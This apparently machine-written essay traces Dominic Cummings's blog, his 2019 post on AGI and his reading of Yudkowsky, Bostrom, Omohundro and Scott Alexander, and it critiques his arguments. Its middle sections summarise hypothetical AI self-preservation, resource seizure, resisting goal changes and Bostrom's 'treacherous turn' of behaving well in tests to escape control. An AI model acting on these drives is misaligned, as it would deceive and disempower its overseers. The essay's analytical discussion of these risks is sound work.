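# Dominic Cummings and the rationalist and AI risk writers he read

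## Cummings, his blog and the writers he read

Dominic Cummings (born 1971) is a British political strategist. He directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum, and later served as chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson. He has also written at great length online, where he recommended several writers who think advanced AI could be dangerous, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom. Commentators came to call him a rationalist, after the community around Yudkowsky and Alexander. How much these writers influenced him is harder to judge and depends partly on what he was already writing about and what they argued.

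Cummings grew up in Durham, studied ancient and modern history at Oxford and spent the mid-1990s in Russia. Back in Britain, he campaigned against joining the euro and spent eight months as director of strategy for the Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith. He worked longest for Michael Gove, who became education secretary in 2010. According to The Independent, he was Gove's special adviser (a political appointee who works for one minister) from 2007 to 2014, though he did not work inside the Department for Education until early 2011.

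Cummings left the department in January 2014 and, he writes in *Dominic Cummings: how the Brexit referendum was won*, planned to carry on studying. Soon after the May 2015 election, a group of MPs, businessmen and campaigners asked him to help build an organisation that could fight the referendum, and he reluctantly agreed. Vote Leave had an office by September, went public in October, became the official Leave campaign in April 2016 and won ten weeks later. His last government post was chief adviser to the prime minister, which he held from July 2019 to November 2020, according to a House of Commons transcript. The BBC's *Dominic Cummings: PM's top adviser leaves No 10 to 'clear the air'* reported that he left after a power struggle inside Downing Street and was expected to keep working from home until mid-December on matters such as mass coronavirus testing.

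### The blog

Before he started his blog, Cummings wrote *Some Thoughts on Education and Political Priorities*, an essay of about 240 pages including endnotes. He wrote it in August 2013, while still in Gove's office, and the Guardian published it that October. Channel 4 News (2013) picked out lines likely to annoy people, such as his description of British education as "between awful and mediocre" and his wish to shrink his own department ruthlessly.

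The essay was about more than schools. In the passages that the blog Isegoria reprinted, Cummings starts by arguing that in most interesting systems, physical or social, many parts feed back on one another, so problems cascade, unintended consequences dominate and nobody can search through all the possibilities in advance. He thought the people in charge of such systems had the wrong training. Britain's typical leader has a degree in politics, philosophy and economics from Oxford, which in his view taught bluffing and left out probability and statistics. According to the New Statesman (2025), he wanted schools and universities to train "synthesisers", people able to follow an interconnected world and act in it. He called this an "Odyssean" education, a term he took from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann for a synthesis of mathematics and natural science with the social sciences and the humanities.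 Dublin Review of Books' *A Modern Utopian* (2020) counted some seventy-seven references to algorithms in the essay.

A reviewer whose piece the University of Bath later republished noted that Cummings's stated goal, making Britain the leading country for education and science, served a deeper aim of securing a "fragile civilisation" against global war, economic cataclysm and conflict over resources. The reviewer admired the essay's range but found little of value in what it said about political economy or social science. The essay's date matters in judging what influenced Cummings, because he was already worried about technology and catastrophe in 2013, a year before two of the best-known works on his later reading list came out.

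The blog is best known for a numbered series, "On the referendum". Romberg, in *Campaign strategy*, counted thirty-three long posts and advised anyone reading only one to choose number 21, the January 2017 review of the campaign. Despite the series title, one instalment deals with ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and PARC, the Xerox laboratory where much of the personal computer was developed. The last entry before Cummings joined Johnson, from June 2019, is about ten thousand words long. According to the London Review of Books' *The Dreamings of Dominic Cummings*, he laments in it the primitive technology that ministers and civil servants have to work with. He wanted rooms where decision-makers could see live data and test their arguments against it.

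Cummings wrote constantly about failing institutions. He complained that Downing Street's effective planning horizon was "ten days at best", and The Political Quarterly summarises his remedy as more rationality, in the form of specialist skills, data and quantitative prediction, plus some "misfit" entrepreneurs. He contrasted Whitehall with a few teams that had done extraordinary things. *The World According to Dominic Cummings*, a reader's digest of his ideas, lists the Manhattan Project, the building of intercontinental missiles, the Apollo programme and PARC, and records his view that most managers had learned nothing from them. *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (Cummings, 2023) still drew on Apollo, opening with epigraphs from *War and Peace*, a former cabinet secretary and George Mueller, who ran the programme. Sam Freedman, who worked closely with Cummings from 2009 to 2013,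 thought the ideas worth engaging with, but in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022) he saw a fundamental flaw in the worldview behind them.

Cummings was more pessimistic about prediction than his reputation suggests. He held that people develop expertise only where the world is regular enough to predict and they get good feedback on their mistakes, and that politics offers neither. Applying this to his own victory with Leave, he pointed out that if about 600,000 people had voted differently, Remain would have won and pundits would have explained why that was inevitable. He added that Leave had perhaps won in spite of his ideas. He also thought that psychologists' work on irrationality had left an exaggerated impression of how irrational people are, since people evolved to avoid disasters whose probability nobody could know.

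In the same essay, Cummings moves from the referendum to near-misses in the Cold War and complains that politicians spend their time on trivia when they could be preventing accidental nuclear war. Technological danger recurs throughout the blog. He borrowed the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "a combustible mixture of ignorance and power" to describe what happens when technology outgrows the people in charge of it. His examples included nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and, by March 2019, AGI.

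### The writers

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people concerned with better reasoning and with risks from AI. It is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Its members typically want to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, and they are drawn to decision theory, cognitive psychology and economics. Their main meeting place is LessWrong, a group blog and forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where much early writing on AI risk appeared. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* is by a former member who ran a twice-monthly reading group on Yudkowsky's collected essays before quitting, and who complained that philosophy as generally practised can be "mind-killing".

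Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer and AI theorist. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has argued for most of the time since then that AI more capable than people would probably be lethal unless its makers first solved some very hard problems. His essays on reasoning from the late 2000s are the rationalist community's founding texts.

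Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist. He wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He covers medicine, politics, statistics and AI, and he reached many people who would not have read LessWrong.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. He was somewhat apart from the other writers because he made his arguments in journals and university-press books. He and Yudkowsky drew on each other's work for years.

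### Existential risk and machines with goals

Bostrom supplied the vocabulary in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A global recession affects everybody, but people recover from it. A genocide is terminal for its victims, but it is local. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

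The definition excludes horrible events from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Bostrom did count the first atomic test of 1945, because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. They were wrong, but he judged a risk by the probability that people could reasonably give it on what they knew. He argued that societies can't learn to manage these risks by trial and error, as they have with most dangers, because they wouldn't get a second try. He also expected markets to undersupply protection, since everybody benefits from it whoever pays.

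He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough order of likelihood among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He gave it one paragraph, in which somebody asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem and the machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

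Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, worked out why a machine with a harmless task might behave like that. His paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) begins with a robot that plays chess. Suppose the robot can compare possible futures and choose the one in which it wins the most games. It can't win games while switched off, so plans in which it stays on score higher. More computing power would help it win, so plans to get more hardware also score higher, including plans to take other people's. A robot with a different goal would play less chess, so plans that let people change its goal score lower. Almost any goal would lead a machine to protect itself and gather resources, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because both help it achieve the goal.

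Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will appear unless designers counteract it, not a feeling. His argument applies only to a system that plans far enough ahead for its own shutdown to matter, represents that shutdown as something that could happen, and ranks outcomes consistently. A program that only picks the best next move meets none of these conditions. Much of the later disagreement is about how closely real AI systems fit this description.

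### How fast machines might improve

These arguments become alarming if the machine is far more capable than the people around it. They usually start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is one of those tasks, so a machine better at it than people could design an even better machine, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion.

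Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) treats an intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment. An AI uses its abilities to improve itself, then uses the improved abilities to improve itself further. The process dies out if each round yields much less than the one before, and runs away if the yield holds up or rises. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each fission sets off, on average, slightly fewer or slightly more than one other.

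Nobody could measure that yield directly, so he looked for indirect evidence. His favourite example was human evolution. A human brain has roughly three or four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection, though slow and blind, produced that difference without any sign of reaching a limit. If extra intelligence had become rapidly harder to find, or rapidly less useful, brains should have stopped growing sooner. An awkward counterexample was that the world has vastly more scientists than it had a century ago without vastly faster science. He replied that a thousand researchers do not add up to one researcher a thousand times as clever. That is reasonable, but the case still rests on analogies, and he presented the paper partly as a plea for somebody to do the calculations properly.

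The economist Robin Hanson had doubted this for years. In an earlier debate, he and Yudkowsky discussed UberTool, an imaginary company that expects its tools for making better tools to improve so fast that it can enter most industries, undercut its rivals and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance, since innovations normally come in small pieces from many firms and leak to others. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something of "the same order of Cool" as the invention of animal brains. He thought AI could be such a thing, and Hanson did not. If Hanson is right, many people and firms will have time to notice trouble and correct it.

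### Competition and Moloch

Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is about competition that pushes everyone into a state none of them wants, a danger that does not require machines. He took the title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, stands for everything monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander read the god as a name for this kind of competition.

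His clearest example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also produces waste that costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. Then somebody invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700 a month.

One owner, Steve, then switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own pollution and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others notice that each of them would also gain $299 by switching off, however many have already done it. Once four hundred filters are off, the polluters earn $600, less than when everybody filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300. Even then the next owner gains by switching off, and this continues until the last filter stops and profits are back at zero. No owner is stupid or wicked, and all of them would prefer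 the lake with filters.

Alexander generalised from this. When people compete hard over one thing, whoever sacrifices some other value to get more of it pulls ahead, and the rest have to do the same or fail. They end up roughly where they started relative to each other, but the value is gone. He applied the pattern to arms races, tax competition between governments and science itself. An authority could make everyone run the filter, but authorities compete as well. He thought that spare resources and physical limits had kept the process in check so far, but that technology weakens both. He hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to end the competition for good.

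### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought most of these strands together in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Optimisation power grows slowly while people do all the work, but once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, ability grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, ability grows even faster. A project that reached this point first might get so far ahead that no rival could stop it.

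Bostrom then asked what such a system would do with its lead. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Under this "orthogonality thesis", we can't assume that a mind clever enough to take over would be wise enough not to. He added a version of Omohundro's argument that survival and resources help whatever the final goal. Together, these arguments make catastrophe the likely default. The machine would not need to hate people to harm them, because they would be in its way and made of atoms it could use.

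Bostrom argued that if an AI system behaves well in tests while it is still weak, this is very little evidence of how it will behave later. A system that had bad goals and understood its position would behave well during testing in order to be released, then change course once nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". The argument depends on the system already being able to plan that far ahead. Critics who expect slower progress also expect clumsier attempts at deception to come first, giving developers time to learn from them.

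The remaining option is to give the machine the right goals from the start, but instructions can easily fail. A system that took an instruction to make people smile literally might paralyse their faces into grins. The alignment problem, as people in the field now call it, is how to make AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue what people want. Bostrom thought solving it might take longer than building the machine. He expected competition to leave even less time, because a team in a close race gains an advantage by putting less effort into safety. He therefore wanted the leading projects to collaborate and to commit early to developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

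## What his blog took from AI risk writers

The best evidence of what Cummings took from these writers before he entered Downing Street is his blog post of 1 March 2019, *On the referendum #31*, though most of it is about other things. He opens with Project Maven, a Pentagon scheme to have software pick out objects in drone footage. Six people, none of them an AI specialist, started it and got working software to intelligence analysts in just over six months. Cummings was more interested in the management than the software. He then goes through precision weapons, drone swarms, Whitehall procurement, China's enthusiasm for systems engineering and the poor security of American missile silos before he gets to AGI. By that point he has told the reader several times that governments can't manage dangerous technology.

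### What a race might cost

Cummings approaches AGI through money. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000 times. He quotes an analysis of how long this could go on. Its author put the cost of the largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million, and reckoned that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. As a ceiling on what America might spend on one experiment, he took the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1% of GDP. In a modern economy that is about $200 billion. The sum is:

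$200 billion ÷ $10 million = 20,000, or about 4.3 tenfold increases

4.3 × 1.1 to 1.4 years = roughly 5 to 6 years

The author focused on what the money would buy. On a middling estimate of how much the brain computes, the largest experiments would within three and a half years use enough computing power to simulate a brain's first eighteen years. On the highest estimates, they would not reach that level within a decade. Cummings added that many experts thought the middling estimate could easily be a thousand times too low.

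Cummings objected only to the history, not to the technical side. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, went to extremes to ensure that money was never a problem, and Cummings was confident that he would have got more than 1% of GDP if he had needed it. Theory, engineering and shortages of resources other than money held the project back. Its cost therefore reflects what the bomb needed and is poor evidence of how much America would have spent. Cummings preferred to use the US defence budget at the height of the Cold War as the comparison, because he expected Washington to treat a Chinese lead in AI as a struggle for survival. He put that budget at five to eight times the 1% figure or more, which raises the ceiling to between $1 trillion and $1.6 trillion.

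He was right about the history, but his point barely changes the forecast. If costs rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a ceiling five to eight times higher extends the trend by only about a year. A Cold War defence budget also had to pay for an army, a navy and an air force, so no government could have put all of it into one experiment. And if engineering and materials limited the bomb, chips, electricity or missing ideas might limit AGI well before money does.

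A reader made a similar objection in the comments. He wrote that physicists understood the principles of the bomb before the project started, so building it was a matter of engineering, while building AGI was not. He also called deep learning a dead end, which now looks wrong. Cummings replied only to the reader's complaint about John von Neumann's support for a first strike on the Soviet Union.

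Cummings thought an AGI race would be more dangerous than the nuclear one. Nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but if nobody solved the alignment problem, AGI could destroy "ABSOLUTELY EVERYTHING", perhaps by rearranging all molecules to serve some "malign" process of optimisation. Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe much the same catastrophe, but they didn't think the process had to be malign. Cummings concluded that frightened politicians would find even more than 8% of GDP. They might if they mainly feared that China would get there first, but a government that feared AGI itself would have a good reason not to build it.

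### When AGI might arrive

Cummings did not commit himself to a date for human-level AI but quoted Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief scientist. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, and had said that human extinction would "probably occur". Given DeepMind's progress since then, Cummings doubted that Legg had lowered his odds. Cummings left out Legg's comment that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years, so the quotation sounds more alarming than the original.

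Two physicists disagreed. Cummings did not name them but ranked them among the smartest people he had ever spoken to. They thought AGI would probably need dozens of Nobel Prize-level ideas. They expected neural networks to follow the same course as quantum computing twenty years earlier, from excitement to a plateau and then disillusion. They would rather have bet on AGI taking 50 to 80 years than 20.

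Cummings said he could not judge between experts, and he used two of Yudkowsky's examples to suggest that experts could not predict progress in their own fields very well. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could use uranium to sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw one three years later. Cummings inferred that even brilliant researchers at the edge of a field often can't tell whether something has a 1% or a 20% chance of happening soon.

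Wright and Fermi were both too pessimistic, which makes the examples rather selective. AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. So the two examples don't prove that AGI is near. But Cummings drew only the modest conclusion that people should put more resources into thinking about the risks. That follows if there is a reasonable chance that AGI comes early, which his physicists had not ruled out.

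### Secrecy and the first attempt

Cummings then asks whether people should develop AGI openly or in secret. He starts with the geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who wanted to force researchers in their field to work openly. Small teams working in secret can't predict what their work will lead to, and people who could predict it have no chance to warn them. Cummings calls this a "blind search algorithm" and thinks it describes AI research too.

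He drew another argument for openness from computer security, where systems whose designers hide the workings have proved easier to break into than systems outsiders can examine and attack. He thought the world had survived nuclear weapons by fluke, even though they are about as centralised and secret as anything can be. He was also willing to "bet a lot" that at least China and Russia had hacked DeepMind, so he assumed dangerous breakthroughs would leak almost at once.

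Openness has worked on the internet partly because people can find a flaw, suffer some damage and repair it. Yudkowsky's account of the alignment problem seemed to rule this out. He asked how anyone could give an AI an off switch that it would neither remove nor press itself, and would keep when it rewrote its own code. When you build something smarter than you, he said, "you have to get it right on the first try". Cummings put the two problems together and asked, "Are we snookered?!" He wondered whether alignment might be harder than building AGI, so that perhaps only an AGI could solve it.

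The dilemma is less strict than he makes it sound, because openness can mean several things. Researchers can publish their plans so that others can object, or publish safety methods so that others can test them. They can do this without releasing the finished system, which might expose everybody to a mistake they can't undo. Earlier in the same post, Cummings had approved of such a compromise by OpenAI, which had described a new language model but held back the full version. He agreed with a writer who compared releasing the full version to publishing a software flaw before anybody could fix it. He also noted that a resourceful person could probably rebuild the model for about $100,000, which is a better argument against relying on secrecy than his guess about spies.

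His nuclear comparison supports his argument less than he wanted. False alarms and lax guards have brought the world close to disaster, but letting more people have warheads would hardly have reduced the danger. The other half of the dilemma depends on Yudkowsky being right that there is only one attempt. Someone who expects the slow, scattered progress that Hanson described would also expect many smaller failures first, which people could learn from. Cummings quotes Yudkowsky on this but doesn't consider the objection.

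### What Cummings added

The part of his argument about politicians drew least on the AI risk writers. Researchers already worried that politicians and the media would go straight from complacency to panic. Cummings thought the researchers were naive about politics. In his experience, very clever technical people overestimate prime ministers and presidents, have little idea how much focus it takes to get anything done in politics, and think that rational argument changes minds. They also assume that a group of very smart people with real power must be working on the most dangerous problems somewhere near the top, and he was sure there was no such group.

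He therefore proposed a "weird alliance" of technical people, political "renegades" and the public, who would surround the insiders and overcome their resistance. The alliance would need to change how powerful people get things done, which he thought would happen only if some freak individual or group turned up, probably in a crisis, or if somebody found a way to change the incentives. It would also need a new institution that could win trust around the world, since he considered the UN "worse than useless" for this. And it would have to win over ordinary people, for example with the prospect that technology could both bring them large personal gains and avert extreme dangers. He promised a separate post about a project that might do all this.

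Cummings took his idea of the danger from the AI risk writers, but the political method in his AGI post looks a lot like Vote Leave's. In his account of the referendum, he described hiring physicists to think about the campaign from first principles, working around most of the MPs on his own side, and aligning with voters who were furious about "corporate looting". In the AGI post he again wanted to use public anger at elites and corporate looters.

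Cummings is persuasive that experts need another route if leaders respond badly to expert argument, but that doesn't show that his method suits the danger. A referendum needs a majority in one country on one day, while a global institution would need America and China to accept limits on a technology that, by his own account, each would regard as a matter of survival. The bad incentives that make him despair of Whitehall would also operate in the new institution, and he doesn't explain how it would escape them.

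### His recommendations

The reading list at the end begins with Ian Hogarth's *AI nationalism*, which Cummings preferred to his own post because Hogarth had deep connections to the field "whereas I am extremely non-expert but interested". He then told anyone interested in AI safety to follow Yudkowsky on Twitter and read "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He called Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" an extremely good essay "about deep problems with our institutions" that also touches on AI. That description is fair, and it suggests he valued the essay mostly for what it said about institutions, which he had been writing about for years.

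Cummings gave his warmest recommendation to Omohundro, whose warning about self-protecting machines he had already quoted at the top of the post and again at the start of the section on AGI. He chose *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* rather than the earlier "The Basic AI Drives". In the later paper, Omohundro repeats the argument about drives and adds a plan to use mathematical proof to build limited systems that are known to be safe, then use those to build more powerful ones.

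The list also includes Marcus Hutter's *Can intelligence explode?* and von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can we survive technology?*, in which von Neumann worried that technology had outrun political institutions. The rest covers drones, Chinese systems theory, the history of computing and several of Cummings's own posts. Yudkowsky, Alexander and Omohundro were a minority on this long list, but they supplied most of its material on AI safety.

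### The rest of the blog

Anyone tracing citations through the blog needs archived copies, because Cummings changed at least one old post. At a press conference on 25 May 2020 he said he had written the year before about the possible threat of coronaviruses. Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* confirmed that the blog had contained no mention of them until 14 April 2020, when a paragraph about SARS appeared in a 2019 post on laboratory accidents. New Statesman (2020) used the blog's sitemap to time the edit at 8.55 that evening. Cummings had, however, warned about pandemics starting in laboratories, and the original post already quoted and linked to the article that the new paragraph came from, which discussed coronaviruses.

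The edit was to a different post from the one about AGI, but it is a reason to be careful with all of them. Archives are of limited help. Taha Yasseri, who also traced the edit, found about 330 saved versions of Cummings's blog, but the earliest is from June 2017, more than three years after the first post. The copy of the AGI post on gwern.net includes a link back from another post of June 2019, so somebody saved it months after publication.

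It is unclear whether Cummings's 2013 essay on education already drew on the AI risk writers. City Journal's *Boris's Brain* lists AI, along with climate change and the rise of China, among the questions that Cummings thought politics was failing to keep up with, but an interest in AI need not have come from the rationalist community. Thompson (2013), in *Dominic Cummings's Thoughts on Education and Political Priorities*, picked out the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the geneticist Robert Plomin and the physicists Stephen Hsu and Alex Wissner-Gross as the contemporary researchers behind the essay. He named none of the AI risk writers, but his list was only a selection, so it doesn't rule them out.

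Cummings's long account of the referendum, from January 2017, supports the same conclusion. To explain the campaign, he draws on Bismarck, the physicist Richard Feynman and a statistical comparison of human and computer chess. He says that rationality is more than "Bayesian updating", the method of revising probabilities that the rationalist community prizes. He also uses the word "rationalists", but sarcastically, to describe David Cameron and George Osborne.

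The Conversation's *What if we ran society not based on the market* dates Cummings's last blog post before he went to Downing Street to 26 June 2019. The long post describes rooms with live data for decision-makers, which he called "Seeing Rooms". He took the ideas from Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about tools for thought, and Bret Victor, a designer of interactive software. Rationalists share Cummings's interest in making better decisions, but neither Nielsen nor Victor is known for writing about AI risk.

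Some readers from the rationalist community pointed others to his blogroll, the list of recommended blogs in the sidebar, for more overlap with writers they knew. A blogroll is weak evidence of influence because it can show that somebody liked a blog, but not why they liked it or when they started reading it.

Cummings's blog shows very little sign of Bostrom or LessWrong before July 2019. He names neither in the text of the March 2019 post, even though AGI safety is one of its main subjects and *Superintelligence* had been the best-known book on it for almost five years. He used material from both circles without saying so. Legg's odds came from LessWrong, and a chart of experts' predictions came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey whose lead author, Katja Grace, worked with colleagues at Bostrom's institute. Cummings may well have read more than he cited, but the writers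 he visibly drew on were Yudkowsky, Omohundro and, for one essay, Alexander.

### Two statements checked against 2026

The $200 billion experiment has not happened. At the growth rate Cummings quoted, a run five years after AlphaGo Zero would have cost between about $40 billion and $350 billion. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around then, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later put the cost at more than $100 million. Costs have kept rising, but even a $10 billion run would be a twentieth of $200 billion. According to the analysis, the trend could not last, so the shortfall counts more against anyone who took the trend as a prediction than against the analysis itself.

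Cummings's prediction about the willingness to spend held up better. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, more than the Manhattan Project comparison allowed for. But he had expected the largest sums to come from frightened governments, and most of the money has come from companies that hope to make a profit. It also pays for many training runs and for serving customers, rather than for a single experiment.

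He also wrote that the tiny number of people who took AI safety extremely seriously had "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world". That was roughly fair in 2019 but is now out of date. The British government set up an institute to test advanced AI systems in 2023, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, himself warned about AI on 30 November 2026. This doesn't show that ministers can deal with the problem well, and Cummings's complaint was always more about competence and incentives than about whether politicians had heard of the danger.

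## How the press and rationalists described him

Political journalists had occasionally read Cummings's blog for years, but it became national news on 2 January 2020, when he used it to recruit staff for Downing Street. The Week's *Weirdos wanted* collected the reactions. The Daily Mail called the post "bizarre", the Telegraph "extraordinary" and the Daily Mirror "bonkers". Over the following months, reporters tried to work out where his ideas came from, while rationalists argued about whether he was one of them.

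### The hiring post

Cummings (2020), in *'Two hands are a lot'*, began with a quotation from Yudkowsky about the "bad Nash equilibrium" in which many governments are stuck. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, as at the lake in Alexander's essay once every owner has switched off the filter. Yudkowsky was explaining that competent people stay out of bad institutions because each of them can see that joining alone would change little. Cummings credited him as "AI Expert, Less Wrong etc", according to *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many effective altruists are also rationalists.

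The quotation suited the post, because Cummings wanted to bring in a lot of unusual people at once. He listed data scientists, software developers, economists, policy experts, project managers, communications experts, junior researchers and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". One junior researcher would be his assistant for a year and have to give up weekday date nights. He wanted weirdos like the characters in William Gibson's novels, such as a woman who feels sick at the sight of Tommy Hilfiger clothes. He promised that within weeks he would "bin" anybody who didn't fit.

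Most of the reading he set was about prediction. He pointed mathematicians to a forecasting tournament won by a mixture of statistics and machine learning, and to a method for predicting chaotic systems. He also gave them a study that found the number and severity of wars between states looked statistically steady despite enormous changes in population, trade and weapons, and asked whether that claim was correct. He recommended all the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect.

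Cummings gave economists who applied two papers from the journal Science to read. One, by Samuel Gershman and colleagues, was about "computational rationality", the idea that a brain or a machine has to weigh the value of a better answer against the time and computing power needed to work it out. The other, by David Parkes and Michael Wellman, was about economic reasoning in AI systems. Applicants also had to watch Bret Victor's talks. For advice on management and risk, Cummings quoted investors and executives, including Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett and Andy Grove.

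None of the people on this reading list belonged to the rationalist community. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Cummings quoted elsewhere in the post, came closest because he had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, but Cummings cited only his remark that great ideas look like bad ones at first. Rationalists admire Pearl and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments Cummings wanted to extend to government. But both men were famous well outside the community, so Cummings could have found their work without it. After the opening quotation, Cummings treated AI as a tool for governing better and did not mention its dangers.

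A critic in the New Statesman asked what all these programs would do, and why anybody who understood the reading list and had other options would work for Cummings. BBC News' *Dominic Cummings and the battle for Downing Street* reported that, by Cummings's own account, 35,000 people had replied to his call for applicants. Gibson told the BBC that he found turning such characters into bureaucrats "quite unnerving".

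The effective altruists were more hopeful. The person who started their thread thought Cummings would be open to ideas about AI safety and prediction markets. Another member cited the March 2019 post and wanted someone on Cummings's team to keep raising those subjects. A third agreed, but wanted to do it without publicly tying the movement to Cummings or any other politician. The same member had found a 2016 article that called Cummings an advocate of effective altruism and then reported that he wanted to mothball the foreign aid department. Most effective altruists would oppose that, so the label may have meant very little.

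### Andrew Sabisky

One of the recruits, Andrew Sabisky, soon caused more trouble than the post had. PoliticsHome's *Downing Street adviser quits amid row over past comments on eugenics, race* described Sabisky, a 27-year-old contractor, as a "super forecaster". The term comes from Tetlock, who found that a few volunteers in his tournaments predicted world events much better than the rest, year after year.

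In 2014 Sabisky had proposed a law to make long-term contraception compulsory from the onset of puberty, so that unplanned pregnancies would not create "a permanent underclass". He had also suggested that black Americans have a lower average IQ than white Americans. Lawless (2020) reported in *British government adviser quits amid furor over comments on IQ, race* that politicians from both main parties called on Johnson to dismiss him. At one briefing, an official spokesperson declined 32 times to disavow the remarks outright.

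Sabisky resigned on 17 February. ITV News' *Downing Street advisor Andrew Sabisky quits amid eugenics comments row* (2020) quoted his complaint about "media hysteria" over his old writing. In another tweet, reported by The Herald, he hoped that Number 10 would hire more people with good records in geopolitical forecasting. Cummings also defended forecasting, telling reporters to read Tetlock's *Superforecasting* instead of ignorant pundits, according to The Irish Times' *Downing Street under fire over hiring of aide*. This didn't answer the critics, who were objecting to Sabisky's views, not his forecasts. A good record on questions with checkable answers is also weak evidence about whether the state should control who has children.

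The best-documented link between Cummings and Sabisky before the job was Cummings's website. Malay Mail (2020) reported that Sabisky had written the remark about contraception there, so he knew the blog more than five years before the hiring post. Lawless connected Sabisky's appointment to that post and did not mention LessWrong or Slate Star Codex. One LessWrong member complained that Cummings had led people to associate forecasting and evidence-based policy with "racists and edgelords", and said that one of those people had a very low opinion of LessWrong.

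Cummings's interest in genes and intelligence was also older than the affair. BBC News traced it to his 2013 education essay, which cited Robert Plomin's finding that genes explained 70% of the variation in children's phonics scores. Some people close to him had advised him to avoid the subject. According to Dublin Review of Books, he also saw no obvious reason to stop rich people from using IVF to select for high predicted IQ, and thought the NHS should then pay for anyone else who wanted to. Voluntary selection is very different from compulsory contraception, and Cummings wrote that accepting genetic influence did not mean giving up on the less fortunate. But the essay is enough to explain, without reference to rationalist forums, why Sabisky's interests might not have put him off.

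### The profiles of 2019 and 2020

By the time Sabisky resigned, journalists had spent more than half a year trying to explain Cummings, mostly through politics and history. Leslie wrote *What does Dominic Cummings want?* (2019) a week after Johnson took office. Harry Lambert profiled Cummings in the New Statesman that September. Early in 2020, Nicholas Watt profiled him for the BBC, and Dixon, in *Cummings, Cognitive Bias, and the NHS*, searched Cummings's blog for clues to what he might do to the health service. The Dublin Review of Books published an article about him in July.

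| Profile | Influences named | Rationalists, AI or existential risk | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Silicon Valley, mathematicians, physicists | Fear of destructive AI, in a remark about a T-shirt | Two talks by Cummings, his blog |
| Lambert | Bismarck, Jean Monnet, Lenin, Milton Friedman | None | Interviews with colleagues, friends and family, his blog |
| BBC News | Thucydides, Bismarck, Lenin, Plomin, Nielsen, Victor | None | Interviews with friends, colleagues and opponents, his blog |
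| Dixon | The Pentagon's research agency, the strategist John Boyd | None, and "rationality" only in the everyday sense | Mainly one blog post of October 2014 |
| Dublin Review of Books | E. O. Wilson, Bismarck, Monnet | AI as a tool of government | The 2013 essay, his blog |

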